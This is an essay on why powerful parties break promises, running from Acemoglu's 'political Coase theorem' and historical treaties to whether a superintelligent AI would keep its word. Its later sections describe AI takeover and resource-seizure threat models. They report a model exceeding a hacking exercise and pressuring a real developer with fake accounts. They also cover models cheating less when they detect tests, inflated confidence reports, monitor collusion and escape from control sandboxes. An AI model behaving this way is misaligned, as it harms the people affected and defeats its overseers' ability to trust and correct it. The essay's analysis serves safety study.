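Suppose a ruler's heavy taxes hold his country's output down to 100 a year, of which he takes 40. If property were secure, the country would produce 150. His subjects could pay him 50 a year to give up power and still keep 100 instead of 60. The economist Ronald Coase is known for the idea that people who can bargain freely will find such a deal, whoever holds the rights at the start.

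Daron Acemoglu asked in 2003 why this does not happen in politics, and answered that nobody can enforce the deal. If the ruler steps down, his subjects have no reason to go on paying him. If he keeps his power, he has no reason to stop at 50 once they have invested. Output therefore stays at 100, although everyone could be richer.

A laboratory experiment in *The Political Coase Theorem* supports the central claim. Groups reached better outcomes when the players had more ways to commit themselves, even when using them required redistributing political power. But the experimenters supplied the means of commitment, which a ruler and his subjects lack.

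### Financiers who could be replaced

*Repudiations and Confiscations by the Medieval State* (Veitch 1986) treats medieval royal finance as a set of self-enforcing agreements, in which a cheated party can only end the relationship. Ending it hardly hurts a king who has found a richer source of money.

Edward I of England expelled the country's Jews in 1290, by which time he seems no longer to have needed their money. Veitch cites a rough estimate that they had no more than £6,000 left in 1274. VoxEU's *The Ricciardi and Edward I* describes how, from 1275, an Italian firm from Lucca collected the new duty on wool exports, worth about £10,000 a year, and advanced him cash in return.

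Barzel notes that Italians were lending in England by 1223, but that Henry III began his ruinous taxes on the Jewish community only around 1240. He suggests that the Crown waited because it could extract more by letting Jewish lenders work while others built up their business. By 1290, then, the community was of little use to the king largely because royal taxes had ruined it.

In *The political economy of expulsion*, Koyama (2010) doubts that the Italians replaced the Jewish lenders. The Italians lent to a tiny elite, whereas Jewish lenders had served landowners across the country. He argues that Edward replaced the Jews with Parliament. Smaller landowners hated the trade in Jewish loans because courtiers bought the loans cheaply and took the estates that secured them. In 1275 Edward agreed to ban Jewish moneylending in exchange for the wool duty.

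In 1290 Edward I needed money again, but Parliament had reason to doubt him because he had a reputation for going back on his word and had considered making Jewish lending legal again in 1285. On Koyama's account, expelling the Jews was the only way to convince Parliament that he would not revive Jewish lending. Parliament voted him a tax assessed at £116,346, the largest that any medieval English king received. Edward thus made his promise credible to Parliament, which he needed, by abandoning people who had depended on his protection.

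Koyama admits we do not know the exact terms of the deal, but his account explains the date of the expulsion better than Veitch's. Both assume the king stopped protecting people who no longer brought in much money. The firm from Lucca did not last either. In 1294, at the start of a war with France, it could not lend Edward the money he wanted, and he seized its assets.

Philip IV of France is a harder case. He expelled the Jews in 1306 and seized their property. According to the Fitzwilliam Museum's *Philip the Fair*, he had the Knights Templar, a wealthy order of warrior monks, arrested on 13 October 1307. By then Italian lenders had a major role in French finance, as Veitch's theory requires, but Philip seized Italian bankers' property too. He may also have had other motives. *A Heresy of State* (Théry, 2013) interprets the Templars' trial as part of the monarchy's attempt to claim the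 papacy's sacred authority. Barzel thought the French records too sparse to test his own theory on them.

### A treaty with the Sioux

In 1868 the United States wanted peace with the Sioux, whose fighters had made the road to Montana's gold fields nearly unusable. In the Treaty of Fort Laramie it agreed to abandon its forts along the road. The treaty also set aside a reservation, including the Black Hills, for the Sioux's "absolute and undisturbed use and occupation". Any later sale of this land would need the signatures of three quarters of their adult men to be valid.

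The balance of power soon shifted against the Sioux. Hunters were destroying the bison herds they lived on, which left many of them dependent on government food. In 1874 an army expedition found gold in the Black Hills. War broke out in 1876, and that August Congress voted to stop the rations unless the Sioux gave up the hills. Officials got signatures from only about a tenth of the men, but Congress took the land anyway in 1877.

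For a long time the courts did not help. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Supreme Court held that Congress could override a similar treaty with the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache, and that judges should presume Congress had acted in good faith. In 1980 the Court dropped that presumption and upheld an award to the Sioux of $17.1 million plus interest, for a total of about $105 million. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land, and the fund has grown to well over $1 billion.

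The Creek Nation did better in *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020). The Court ruled 5–4 that, for purposes of criminal law, a large area of eastern Oklahoma was still the reservation the United States had promised in the nineteenth century, because Congress had never clearly said otherwise. Under the ruling, Congress may still break such a promise, but it must do so openly.

The political scientist Arthur Spirling compared the wording of nearly 600 treaties and agreements with Native American nations. The terms became harsher over the nineteenth century as the United States grew stronger. In 1871 Congress stopped the president from making treaties with these nations, but the change had little effect on the terms.

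The East India Company abandoned its partners in Bengal much faster. In 1757 its commander, Robert Clive, secretly agreed to make Mir Jafar, a general in the Bengali army, ruler of Bengal in return for huge payments. A merchant named Omichund, who had helped arrange the plot, threatened to reveal it unless he got a share. Clive showed him a fake treaty that promised him one, and told him after the victory at Plassey that he would get nothing.

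Mir Jafar got his throne, but he needed the Company's troops to keep it. In 1760, when he fell behind on his payments, the Company replaced him with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim, who gave it three rich districts. Mir Jafar had broken his side of the bargain too, so the case is not a pure test. But in 1763, after falling out with Mir Qasim, the Company put Mir Jafar back on the throne, although he was no more reliable.

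### Promises that outlasted the need

In the Treaty of Canandaigua of 1794, the United States promised the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, $4,500 in goods every year. It also promised never to disturb the Seneca, one of the Haudenosaunee nations, on their land. The government still sends the Haudenosaunee cloth, which costs it little, but it broke the more expensive promise in the 1960s, when it flooded about 10,000 acres of Seneca land behind the Kinzua Dam.

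The United States has also kept a promise to give up something valuable to a weak country. In 1977 it agreed to give Panama the canal, and at the end of 1999 it did so, when no rival could have forced it to. It still had reasons to keep its word, since a canal in a hostile country is easy to sabotage and other Latin American governments were watching. The two countries had also run the canal together for twenty years, so the promise was already partly carried out. But in January 2025 President Trump said that the United States would take the canal back.

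Some rulers have given up power voluntarily. King Jigme Singye Wangchuck of Bhutan commissioned a constitution that lets parliament remove the monarch if voters approve in a referendum, then abdicated in 2006, before the first parliamentary elections. There was little public demand for any of this. Acemoglu's argument about why rulers cannot easily sell their power does not explain why a ruler would give it up without compensation.

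Other rulers gave up power because they expected to win it back. Dan Slater and Joseph Wong argue that ruling parties in Taiwan and South Korea allowed free elections while they were still strong enough to do well in them. Taiwan's ruling party won the first direct presidential election, in 1996. A party that expects to do well in elections does not need its opponents to promise compensation.

### Can votes make a promise last?

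Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2000 that European elites gave poorer men the vote because no smaller promise would have been credible. Suppose workers can threaten a revolution only in an occasional crisis. A revolution would ruin the elite and be worth 4 a year to the workers, or 40 in total at a discount factor of 0.9. The elite can offer them 10 in any crisis year, but has no reason to pay them in quiet years.

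If a crisis comes one year in five, the workers expect 10 now and an average of 2 in each later year. That is worth 28 in total, so they revolt. Getting the vote and using it to win 5 every year would be worth 50, so they would accept that instead.

Now suppose a crisis comes every other year. Payments in crisis years alone are then worth 55, so the elite can keep the peace without giving people the vote. Under this theory, then, people who can often threaten the elite are less likely to get the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson thought this might explain why Germany, with its strong socialist movement, built a welfare state before it became a democracy.

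Stronger evidence comes from the local assemblies that the tsar created in Russia in 1864. Paul Dower and colleagues found that peasants received fewer seats in districts where they had rebelled more often. A simpler theory, in which rulers give most to those they fear most, would predict the opposite.

Evidence from Britain also suggests that fear mattered. Earl Grey, the prime minister behind the Reform Act of 1832, said his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that places close to the farm riots of 1830–31 were more likely to elect reformers in 1831.

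Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico think no threat was needed. They argue that much of the elite gained from a wider electorate, because politicians who must please many voters spend more on public services, such as clean water, and less on favours for a few. Britain's reform of 1884, which came in calmer times, may fit their explanation better. The explanations are compatible, and different reforms could have had different causes.

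Acemoglu and Robinson's argument also depends on votes being harder to take back than money. This was not so in the American South. From 1870 the Constitution barred states from denying men the vote because of race, but federal troops stopped protecting Black voters in 1877, and Southern states later used poll taxes and literacy tests to exclude them. In Louisiana the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904. Voting had given Black Southerners a share of power, but they could not defend it once the national government lost interest in protecting them.

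### Rulers who live on oil

If rulers keep promises because they need taxpayers, a ruler with enough oil should feel less bound by them. Michael Ross reported in 2001 that countries with more oil were less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that these countries might have been autocratic anyway. They followed each country over time, in some cases back to the nineteenth century, and found that governments did not generally become more autocratic as their oil income grew.

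Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied that foreign companies kept much of the profit until governments nationalised their oil industries, mostly in the 1970s. After that, they found, oil did make a move to democracy less likely. This fits the theory, since oil can free a ruler from depending on taxpayers only if he gets the money. It also means the evidence comes from only a few decades.

The treatment of oil companies is a more direct measure of whether rulers keep their word than democracy is. Before a company drills, the government needs its money and skill. Afterwards the company cannot take the wells away, a problem that the economist Raymond Vernon called the "obsolescing bargain". Sergei Guriev, Anton Kolotilin and Konstantin Sonin found that between 1960 and 2006 governments were more likely to seize oil companies' assets when the oil price was high and where checks on the executive were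 weak. Norway, which had strong institutions before it found oil, also took more from the companies when prices rose in the 1970s, but did so by passing a tax.

Rulers with oil may still need their subjects for other things. Kuwait's government gets almost all its revenue from oil, yet the country has had an elected parliament for much of the time since 1963. The emir suspended it in 1976 and again in 1986. After Iraq invaded in 1990, the exiled ruling family wanted the opposition's support and promised to restore parliament. Kuwaitis elected a new one in 1992. In May 2024 a later emir, who faced no such danger, suspended parliament for up to four years.

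## Would a superintelligent AI have reason to keep its word to people?

Even a ruler funded by oil needs people to guard the wells and run the country, but an AI might one day need nobody. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people at nearly every task that matters for gaining and using power. It might also be misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its makers or users intended. People would then face a ruler that may not care about them at all. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, uses economists' theories of predatory rulers to ask how such an AI would treat people.

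In Thompson's example, the AI's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and it needs zinc, which people own. It gives no weight to human welfare, so it will buy zinc only if buying yields more paperclips than stealing. Thompson removes people's protections one at a time and finds that the AI usually still does not take everything.

### Four ways to restrain a predator

In the first case, governments can still punish the AI, for example by fining it or cutting off its electricity. It buys zinc if it expects punishment for theft. But punishing the AI hurts people too. If they lose 20 from a theft but would lose 30 by recovering the zinc and punishing the AI, they will let the theft go. The AI can work this out, so it steals.

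In the second case, the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong AIs control the neighbouring areas. If it takes everything, people will move some of their zinc production to a rival's territory, so it may take a share small enough that they stay. The threat of moving restrains the AI only if a rival would take less, which Thompson assumes. If the AIs agree to take the same share, people gain nothing by moving.

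In the third case, people cannot leave. The AI can seize everything at once or tax them every year, and a patient AI prefers to tax them for the same reason as Olson's stationary bandit. It may also gain by limiting itself to a fixed tax rate, because people would then produce more. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan and can back itself up. But its discount factor, δ, could be low if it expects some company to build a stronger AI next year, much as a king's could be low if he fears losing his throne.

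In the last case, the AI has only one chance to take from people. They respond by producing just enough to live on, so there is little to steal. The AI can still pay them in advance to produce more. Suppose the trade would be worth 50 to the AI if the zinc arrived today, and it could earn 40 by ignoring people and doing something else. It will pay in advance if it values a gain at delivery time at least 0.8 times as much as the same gain today. People do not have to trust the AI, because they already have their payment. However, the model ends when they deliver the zinc, so the AI never has a chance to take the payment back.

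Thompson concludes that an AI would prey on people without restraint only if they could neither punish nor escape it and it was impatient. Even if he is right, people may fare very badly. He says the third case also covers slavery, in which the AI would feed, educate and care for its slaves if that made them more productive.

### When seizure pays better every year

The third case is the most important for a superintelligence with no rivals. Let S be what the AI gains in the year it seizes everything, T what it gains each year by taxing, and s what it gains in each year after a seizure. It taxes if

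T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

Suppose that S is 100 and T is 30, and that s is only 10 because people who have lost everything produce little. The AI then taxes if δ is at least 0.78. If δ is 0.95, taxing is worth 600 to the AI today and seizing is worth 290.

Now suppose the AI has robots that can run the mines without people, so s is 60. At the same δ, seizure is worth 1,240, and taxing is still worth 600. The AI would prefer taxing only if δ were at least 1.75, but δ cannot exceed 1.

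| Yearly gain after seizure (s) | Lowest δ at which the AI taxes |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.88 |
| 25 | 0.93 |
| 30 or more | None |

Thompson's argument depends on the assumption that T is larger than s, meaning that the AI gets more by leaving people in charge of the mines and taxing them than by running the mines itself. An s of 60 violates this assumption. The AI's patience then no longer protects anyone, because seizure brings in more this year and at least as much in every later year. This can happen without any change in the AI's goals. It could tax people sincerely while s was 10 and seize everything once its robots had improved.

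Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI and suggests that it would have little reason to steal. But an AI that does not need human labour may still want resources such as zinc. Thompson adds that if the AI harmed people as a side effect of its work, by polluting for example, they might pay it to stop. Acemoglu's objection to buying out a ruler applies to this payment too, since nobody could make the AI keep its side of the deal.

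### Would human work still be worth something?

Thompson expects T to stay above s because of comparative advantage, the principle that someone who is better at everything can still gain by leaving some tasks to others. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in lost fees. She is better off paying an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long. Similarly, an AI might hire people to maintain its computers so that it could use its chips for something more valuable.

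Whether an AI gains by hiring people depends on what it is short of. People do not need advanced chips to live, so an AI that is short of chips can gain by hiring them. But people do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would do better to take the energy people were using and do the work itself more efficiently.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, argues that the principle also assumes that both traders survive and keep what they own. Suppose a man's work is worth 3 a day to an AI, and the land and energy that keep him alive would be worth 10. The AI gains up to 3 by trading with him instead of leaving him alone, but it gains 10 by taking his land and energy. As Yudkowsky notes, it is not always profitable to give a horse enough hay to live on. According to a comment in *Comparative advantage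 and AI*, the theorem shows that trade is at least as good for each side as being left alone, but does not rule out one side doing even better by killing the other and taking its goods.

*AGI will not make labor worthless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more hopefully that people are unlikely to be replaced as horses were, because people are far from perfect substitutes for AIs. But its author agreed with a reader who objected that comparative advantage guarantees people work and does not guarantee that the work will pay enough to eat. The post also predicts that people will own the AIs and spend the profits on one another's services. That spending would support wages, but the prediction assumes that the AIs respect human ownership.

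A superintelligence might give up very little by sparing people, since Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compares asking for that share to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but he has no reason to pay. The comparison depends on at least one AI wanting all the sunlight it could get. Yudkowsky expects this because companies profit from AIs that pursue hard problems tenaciously, and will replace any that settle for less.

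Because the AI would give up little by sparing Earth, even a weak reason to keep its word might be enough for it to do so. Honour and reputation are two possible reasons.

### Honour and reputation

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, doubt that either would work. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the book's website, describes a hypothetical AI that is indifferent to people but still weak enough for them to shut down. People let it grow in return for its promise of a large share of the universe's resources.

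Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people have a sense of honour because our ancestors dealt with the same partners repeatedly. A good reputation helped them in the long run, but evolution could not easily produce people who calculated when their reputation was worth protecting. Instead, it gave them a general dislike of cheating, which is why they sometimes keep promises that no longer benefit them. Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason to expect AI training, which is a different process, to produce the same instinct. Even human honour is not very reliable, as the broken treaties with Native Americans show.

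Training might give an AI a reason to keep its word, since developers use human writing to train AIs and can reward them for acting honourably. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep their promises for this reason, but they expect the training to fail as an AI becomes far more capable. They compare its early promises to those an adult made at the age of four. Nobody can test their prediction on a superintelligence before one exists. But people who let an AI become far more capable would be relying on the opposite prediction, as a lender to a devout king relies on a conscience he cannot see.

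Reputation fails to hold the AI to its word for a simpler reason. If two parties know they will deal with each other exactly ten times, neither loses anything by cheating the tenth time, because the other has no later chance to punish it. The AI is in the same position once people can no longer punish it.

This agrees with Thompson more than it may seem. Thompson's AI has no honour either, and it leaves people something only because it gains by doing so. Both accounts predict that an AI will break its word if it would gain more by seizing what people have. Neither fully covers an AI that has to deal with other AIs. The United States handed over the Panama Canal partly because other governments were watching, and an AI might likewise care what other AIs learned from how it treated people.

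### Giving AIs something to lose

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, propose changing the law before AIs become that strong. Today an AI is its owner's property. The company that owns a misaligned AI has good reason to shut it down or retrain it, so the AI has reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein count either response as an attack and give the two sides these payoffs:

| | People leave the AI alone | People attack |
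|---|---|---|
| AI leaves people alone | 3,000 each | AI 0, people 5,000 |
| AI attacks | AI 5,000, people 0 | 1,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. A contract not to attack would not help, because the winner could destroy the courts meant to enforce it.

A legal right not to be deleted might not help either. The AI will submit to people's demands only if this leaves it with more than the 1,000 it expects from a fight. People will limit themselves to those demands only if they get more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. Both conditions can be met if there is 5,000 to divide, but not if there is only 3,999. People also lose by every concession, so the AI has reason to doubt that they will keep making concessions.

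Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. An AI could then develop a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and a court could enforce the deal. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 trades each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

That sum gives future trades the same weight as present ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would only require more trades, but it also limits what even endless trade is worth today. With a yearly discount factor (δ) of 0.95, one trade a week for ever is worth about 3,040, which is still less than the gain from attacking. One trade a day is worth about 21,300, which is more than that gain. The proposal therefore needs reasonably patient parties and a large volume of trade, which Salib and Goldstein expect.

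Even then, peace is not certain. Each side would rather trade if it expects the other to trade, but would rather attack if it expects an attack. This is another coordination problem, and Salib and Goldstein hope the law can help by showing each side what to expect. They suggest granting the rights early, while people could still refuse. People would then be giving something up, so AIs would have more reason to believe that people meant it.

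The rights would also make it possible to punish AIs. A fine could deter an AI with savings, but not one that expects its owner to delete it anyway. Like Schelling's corporation, an AI with property could make promises because others could sue it.

Salib and Goldstein cite research by Saumitra Jha as evidence that trade discourages violence. Jha found less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other. In a later experiment by Jha and Moses Shayo, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These studies support the general idea, but the groups in them could not have replaced each other's labour with machines.

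Salib and Goldstein accept that the rights would stop protecting people if human labour lost its value. The AI might still trade for things that people owned, but only until it had bought what it wanted. After that, it would do best to seize the rest. They also write that if the first AI considered for rights is already strong enough to defeat humanity with little loss to itself, people will die whether or not it is given rights.

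They also recognise that a weaker AI might use its earnings to become that strong. They would forbid AIs to buy weapons or to improve themselves without human oversight. They suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs tried to take over, so that AIs would lose more by attacking. These measures might delay the danger, but the rules work only while someone can enforce them.

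Salib and Goldstein think the gamble is worth taking because, in their model, a moderately powerful AI without rights attacks anyway. If people could control such AIs for many years without giving them rights, letting them grow rich would be a much greater risk.

### Would other AIs defend people's property?

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi offers a reason for AIs to respect people's property even when human labour is worthless. Alaska's wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the Constitution to take it and would easily win a civil war. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because taking it would make everyone else wonder whose property was next. People would stop investing, and the economy would collapse.

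A society of many AIs might reason in the same way. If they seized human property, each would have to worry about losing its own. Even an AI that cared only about paperclips might prefer to earn wages, invest them and buy paperclips, because a revolution could fail. In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (AXRP, 2026), Assadi proposes giving property rights only to AIs whose desires persist from one situation to another, which excludes models such as Claude Opus 4.5.

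Assadi lists three ways the arrangement could fail:

- A single AI becomes so powerful that it does not need anyone else's trust.
- Some AIs cooperate so well that they do not need property rules among themselves.
- The AIs keep property rules for themselves and leave people out.

In January 2026 Assadi estimated a 5 to 10 percent chance that better software alone would cause a runaway increase in AI ability, and so thought the first failure unlikely. On the second failure, Assadi argues that AIs would still find it hard to make commitments to one another, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree. They think superintelligences could learn to read one another's minds well enough to make binding deals.

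The third failure is the most serious because it requires neither a single dominant AI nor perfect cooperation. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that people have property law but never applied it to dodos. Assadi replies that animals cannot negotiate with us, but people can talk to AIs. Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet his property is safe from it.

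But the ice cream seller and Amazon operate under the same law, and the same courts protect them both. A closer comparison is the United States' taking of the Black Hills from the Sioux. The Sioux could certainly negotiate, but the United States took their land without making its own citizens doubt their title deeds. Assadi argues that the earlier removal of the Cherokees made other nations less willing to trust American offers and later wars harder to avoid. These consequences did not stop the government from taking more land.

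In Weingast's game, the favoured group defends the victim only if it expects to be next. The AIs would be in the favoured group's position. A rule that AIs may own property and people may not would be easy for every AI to understand, so seizing human property need not make any of them feel less safe.

Assadi answers that the division between AIs and people is only one of many possible divisions, and that denying AIs rights would make it more important. Slave revolts, for example, have led to indiscriminate killing of free people. If AIs instead gained power gradually, within companies that also employed people, alliances might include both AIs and people.

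Mixed ownership might protect people better than goodwill, just as foreign bondholders can be protected when a country's own banks hold the same bonds. If AIs and people held shares in the same companies and lent to the same banks, AIs could not easily seize people's holdings without damaging their own. But Argentina managed to separate foreign bondholders from its own, and a superintelligence would probably be better at separating people's holdings from those of AIs. It might also be able to do so legally. *Superintelligence and Law* predicts that AI agents will produce and enforce law as they take over writing, interpreting and administering it. They could then change the rules about who may own property.

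## Can a commitment be built into an AI before it outgrows its enforcers?

An AI that nobody can punish will keep a promise only if it still wants to or cannot break the promise. People have to arrange this while they can still retrain the AI, inspect it or switch it off. They could train it to respect the law, have a machine check its actions, or divide power among several AIs.

### Training an AI to obey the law

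*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, be designed to obey human laws. Such an agent would refuse to break the law even when breaking it would benefit the person or company it works for (*The Law-Following AI Framework*, 2025).

This matters most in government. Dragu and Polborn's ruler obeys the law because he expects his officials to stall on illegal orders. If he replaced them with AIs that followed every order, he could ignore the law. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) therefore argues that before governments give AI agents power, they should verify that the agents will obey the law even when told not to.

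Some developers already train AIs on written principles. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) outlines the general method. A model first learns from answers revised to fit the principles, and is then rewarded for answers that follow them.

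Anthropic can rewrite Claude's constitution, and the blogger thezvi thinks it is far too early to make that difficult (*Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*). Keeping the document easy to change is sensible while it may contain mistakes, but it means the constitution binds Anthropic no more than a statute binds a sovereign who can repeal it.

Obeying the law may not be enough either. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that existing laws may not forbid some acts that are harmless when people do them but harmful at an AI's speed and scale.

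### How well does the training hold?

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models choose a supplier for a company. A regulation required a certified supplier, but certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much as the others. Across all conditions in the main comparison, the models complied between 43.5 and 89.5 percent of the time.

Mentioning a fine could make compliance worse. Gemini 3 Flash always obeyed when told only that the regulation required certification. When also told that a breach would probably go unnoticed and carried a fine of $2,400, it obeyed 34 percent of the time. The cheapest supplier saved the company the same amount, so breaking the rule was profitable on average. Five of the twelve models obeyed every time even with the fine, so some training produces firmer rule-following. But pressure from managers or employees caused large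 failures across the group.

*ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) tested six AI agents by asking them to copy the front pages of 1,626 websites that forbid automated copying. Five of the six almost never refused a plain request. When shown the sites' terms and a strong legal warning, the agents complied with the ban between 14 and 86 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 refused almost every request that told it to ignore a site's terms, even when the site allowed copying, so it was probably reacting to the wording of the request and not to the law. The breach was minor, and human volunteers complied about as rarely as the agents, so we can learn little from the test about serious crimes.

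In a more serious case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code.

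Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. The model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were not real. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar results. Good principles may therefore fail because an AI misjudges when they apply, much as a devout king could persuade himself that he was not breaking his oath.

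### When the model suspects a test

Newer Claude models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models noticing they were being tested. Apollo Research (2025) had warned that a model that thinks its honesty is being tested may act more honestly than usual.

Under its constitution, Claude is meant to behave the same whether or not it thinks anyone is watching. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of the transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity linked its awareness of being tested to a particular choice it made. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimated how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

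A small experiment suggests that telling an AI its behaviour is being measured can change that behaviour a lot. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated in 34 percent of runs. After peralice added one line saying that the task measured agents' behaviour, it cheated in 7 percent. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. This was a few days' work on a single task, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

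Still, they show why good test results can mislead. A model that cheats 34 percent of the time has less than a 2 percent chance of completing ten independent runs without cheating. For one that cheats 7 percent of the time, the chance is 48 percent. So if the model recognises the tests, ten clean runs are weak evidence of how it behaves when it thinks nobody is watching. More tests of the same kind would only measure its behaviour under test more precisely.

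UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

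People cannot rely on an AI to report how far to trust it either. Suppose an AI has a 70 percent chance of doing a task properly, but may act without approval only if it reports at least 80 percent. A common way of scoring forecasts penalises the square of the error, so reporting 80 percent instead of 70 lowers the AI's score by 0.1², or 0.01 points, on average. The AI will exaggerate if acting without approval is worth more to it than that. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*.

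### Programs that can prove each other honest

Testing would matter less if people could read an AI's future decisions directly. Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, MIRI, studied how programs might cooperate if they could read each other's code. In 2014 it described FairBot, a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma and cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. If the opponent never cooperates, FairBot finds no proof and doesn't cooperate either.

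Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each must first find a proof about the other, and even if their programmers used different languages. This follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. If you can prove that a statement would be true if there were a proof of it, then you can prove the statement itself. If there were a proof that both FairBots cooperate, each would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true. Each FairBot can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both cooperate, and it therefore cooperates.

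FairBot rewards honesty, because it cooperates only with programs that really will cooperate with it. But this works only for those who can read the other side's code. MIRI also designed PrudentBot, which cooperates with other careful programs but exploits some that cooperate too readily.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares people to a buyer who knows nothing about cars. Suppose a working car is worth $10,000 to him, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000. He should buy only if the car has at least an 80 percent chance of working. But a seller who sees that the buyer cannot tell a working car from a broken one will offer him a broken one.

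An AI could offer people tools for reading its mind, but they would not know whether the tools worked. They would also have to predict how it would think after becoming a superintelligence, which even the AI might not be able to do. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people could in principle understand an AI this well, but they object that people do not yet and may build a superintelligence first.

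### Contracts that check each action

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, check what an AI does instead of what it intends. In their example, a family hires a travel agency's AI to book a trip and obtain a visa. The system works as follows:

1. Both sides write the terms in a precise formal language. The AI may spend at most €2,000, send the family's passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10.
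2. The AI works inside a sealed program called the Airlock, which holds the passport and the agency's €300 fee. The AI can act on the world only through the Airlock's tools.
3. Each time the AI wants to act, it must supply a mathematical proof that the action cannot break the terms.
4. The Airlock checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is correct.

Let D(i, s, s′) mean that action i, begun in situation s, could lead to situation s′, and let C(s′) mean that s′ satisfies the terms. The AI must prove that

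D(i, s, s′) ⇒ C(s′)

for every possible s′, and for every s that fits what it can see. Suppose it has already committed €900. It can prove that a booking capped at €1,000 is safe, since the total cannot exceed €1,900. If the price might rise to €1,200, no proof exists and the Airlock refuses.

The agency's AI first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission but has no qualifying rating. Later a fraudulent email tells it to send the passport to a stranger. The Airlock blocks both actions without having to detect the bribe or the fraud. It also releases the fee once the AI proves that the trip is booked and the visa granted, so the family cannot refuse to pay.

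Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the terms hold for any AI, even a hostile one. The proof depends on several things outside the AI:

- The AI has no way around the Airlock.
- The Airlock's software and its proof checker work correctly.
- The descriptions of what each tool can do are accurate.
- The written terms express what the parties wanted.

These are reasonable assumptions for a travel agent, and engineers can check them once and reuse them. A superintelligence might make any of them false, for example by finding a flaw in the software or persuading the Airlock's operator to let it out. The Airlock is an enforcer that acts before a breach rather than after, so it too works only while the AI cannot overpower it.

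It also protects only what people can write down. Yudkowsky and Soares note that nobody knows of a theorem that would show an AI is good for everyone and could also be proved for an AI dealing with an unpredictable world.

### Can AIs keep one another in check?

People could also avoid depending on a single AI. Developers already have one AI monitor another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. As with vetoes, extra monitors help only if they differ, since copies of one model with the same blind spots will miss the same harmful acts.

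The monitors might also collude with the AI they are watching. If advanced AIs can verify each other's intentions as FairBots do, they could agree to share power among themselves and leave people out. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest another method that would not need this verification. Two superintelligences could jointly supervise the building of a third that both trusted, then gradually hand it power until it could enforce their deal.

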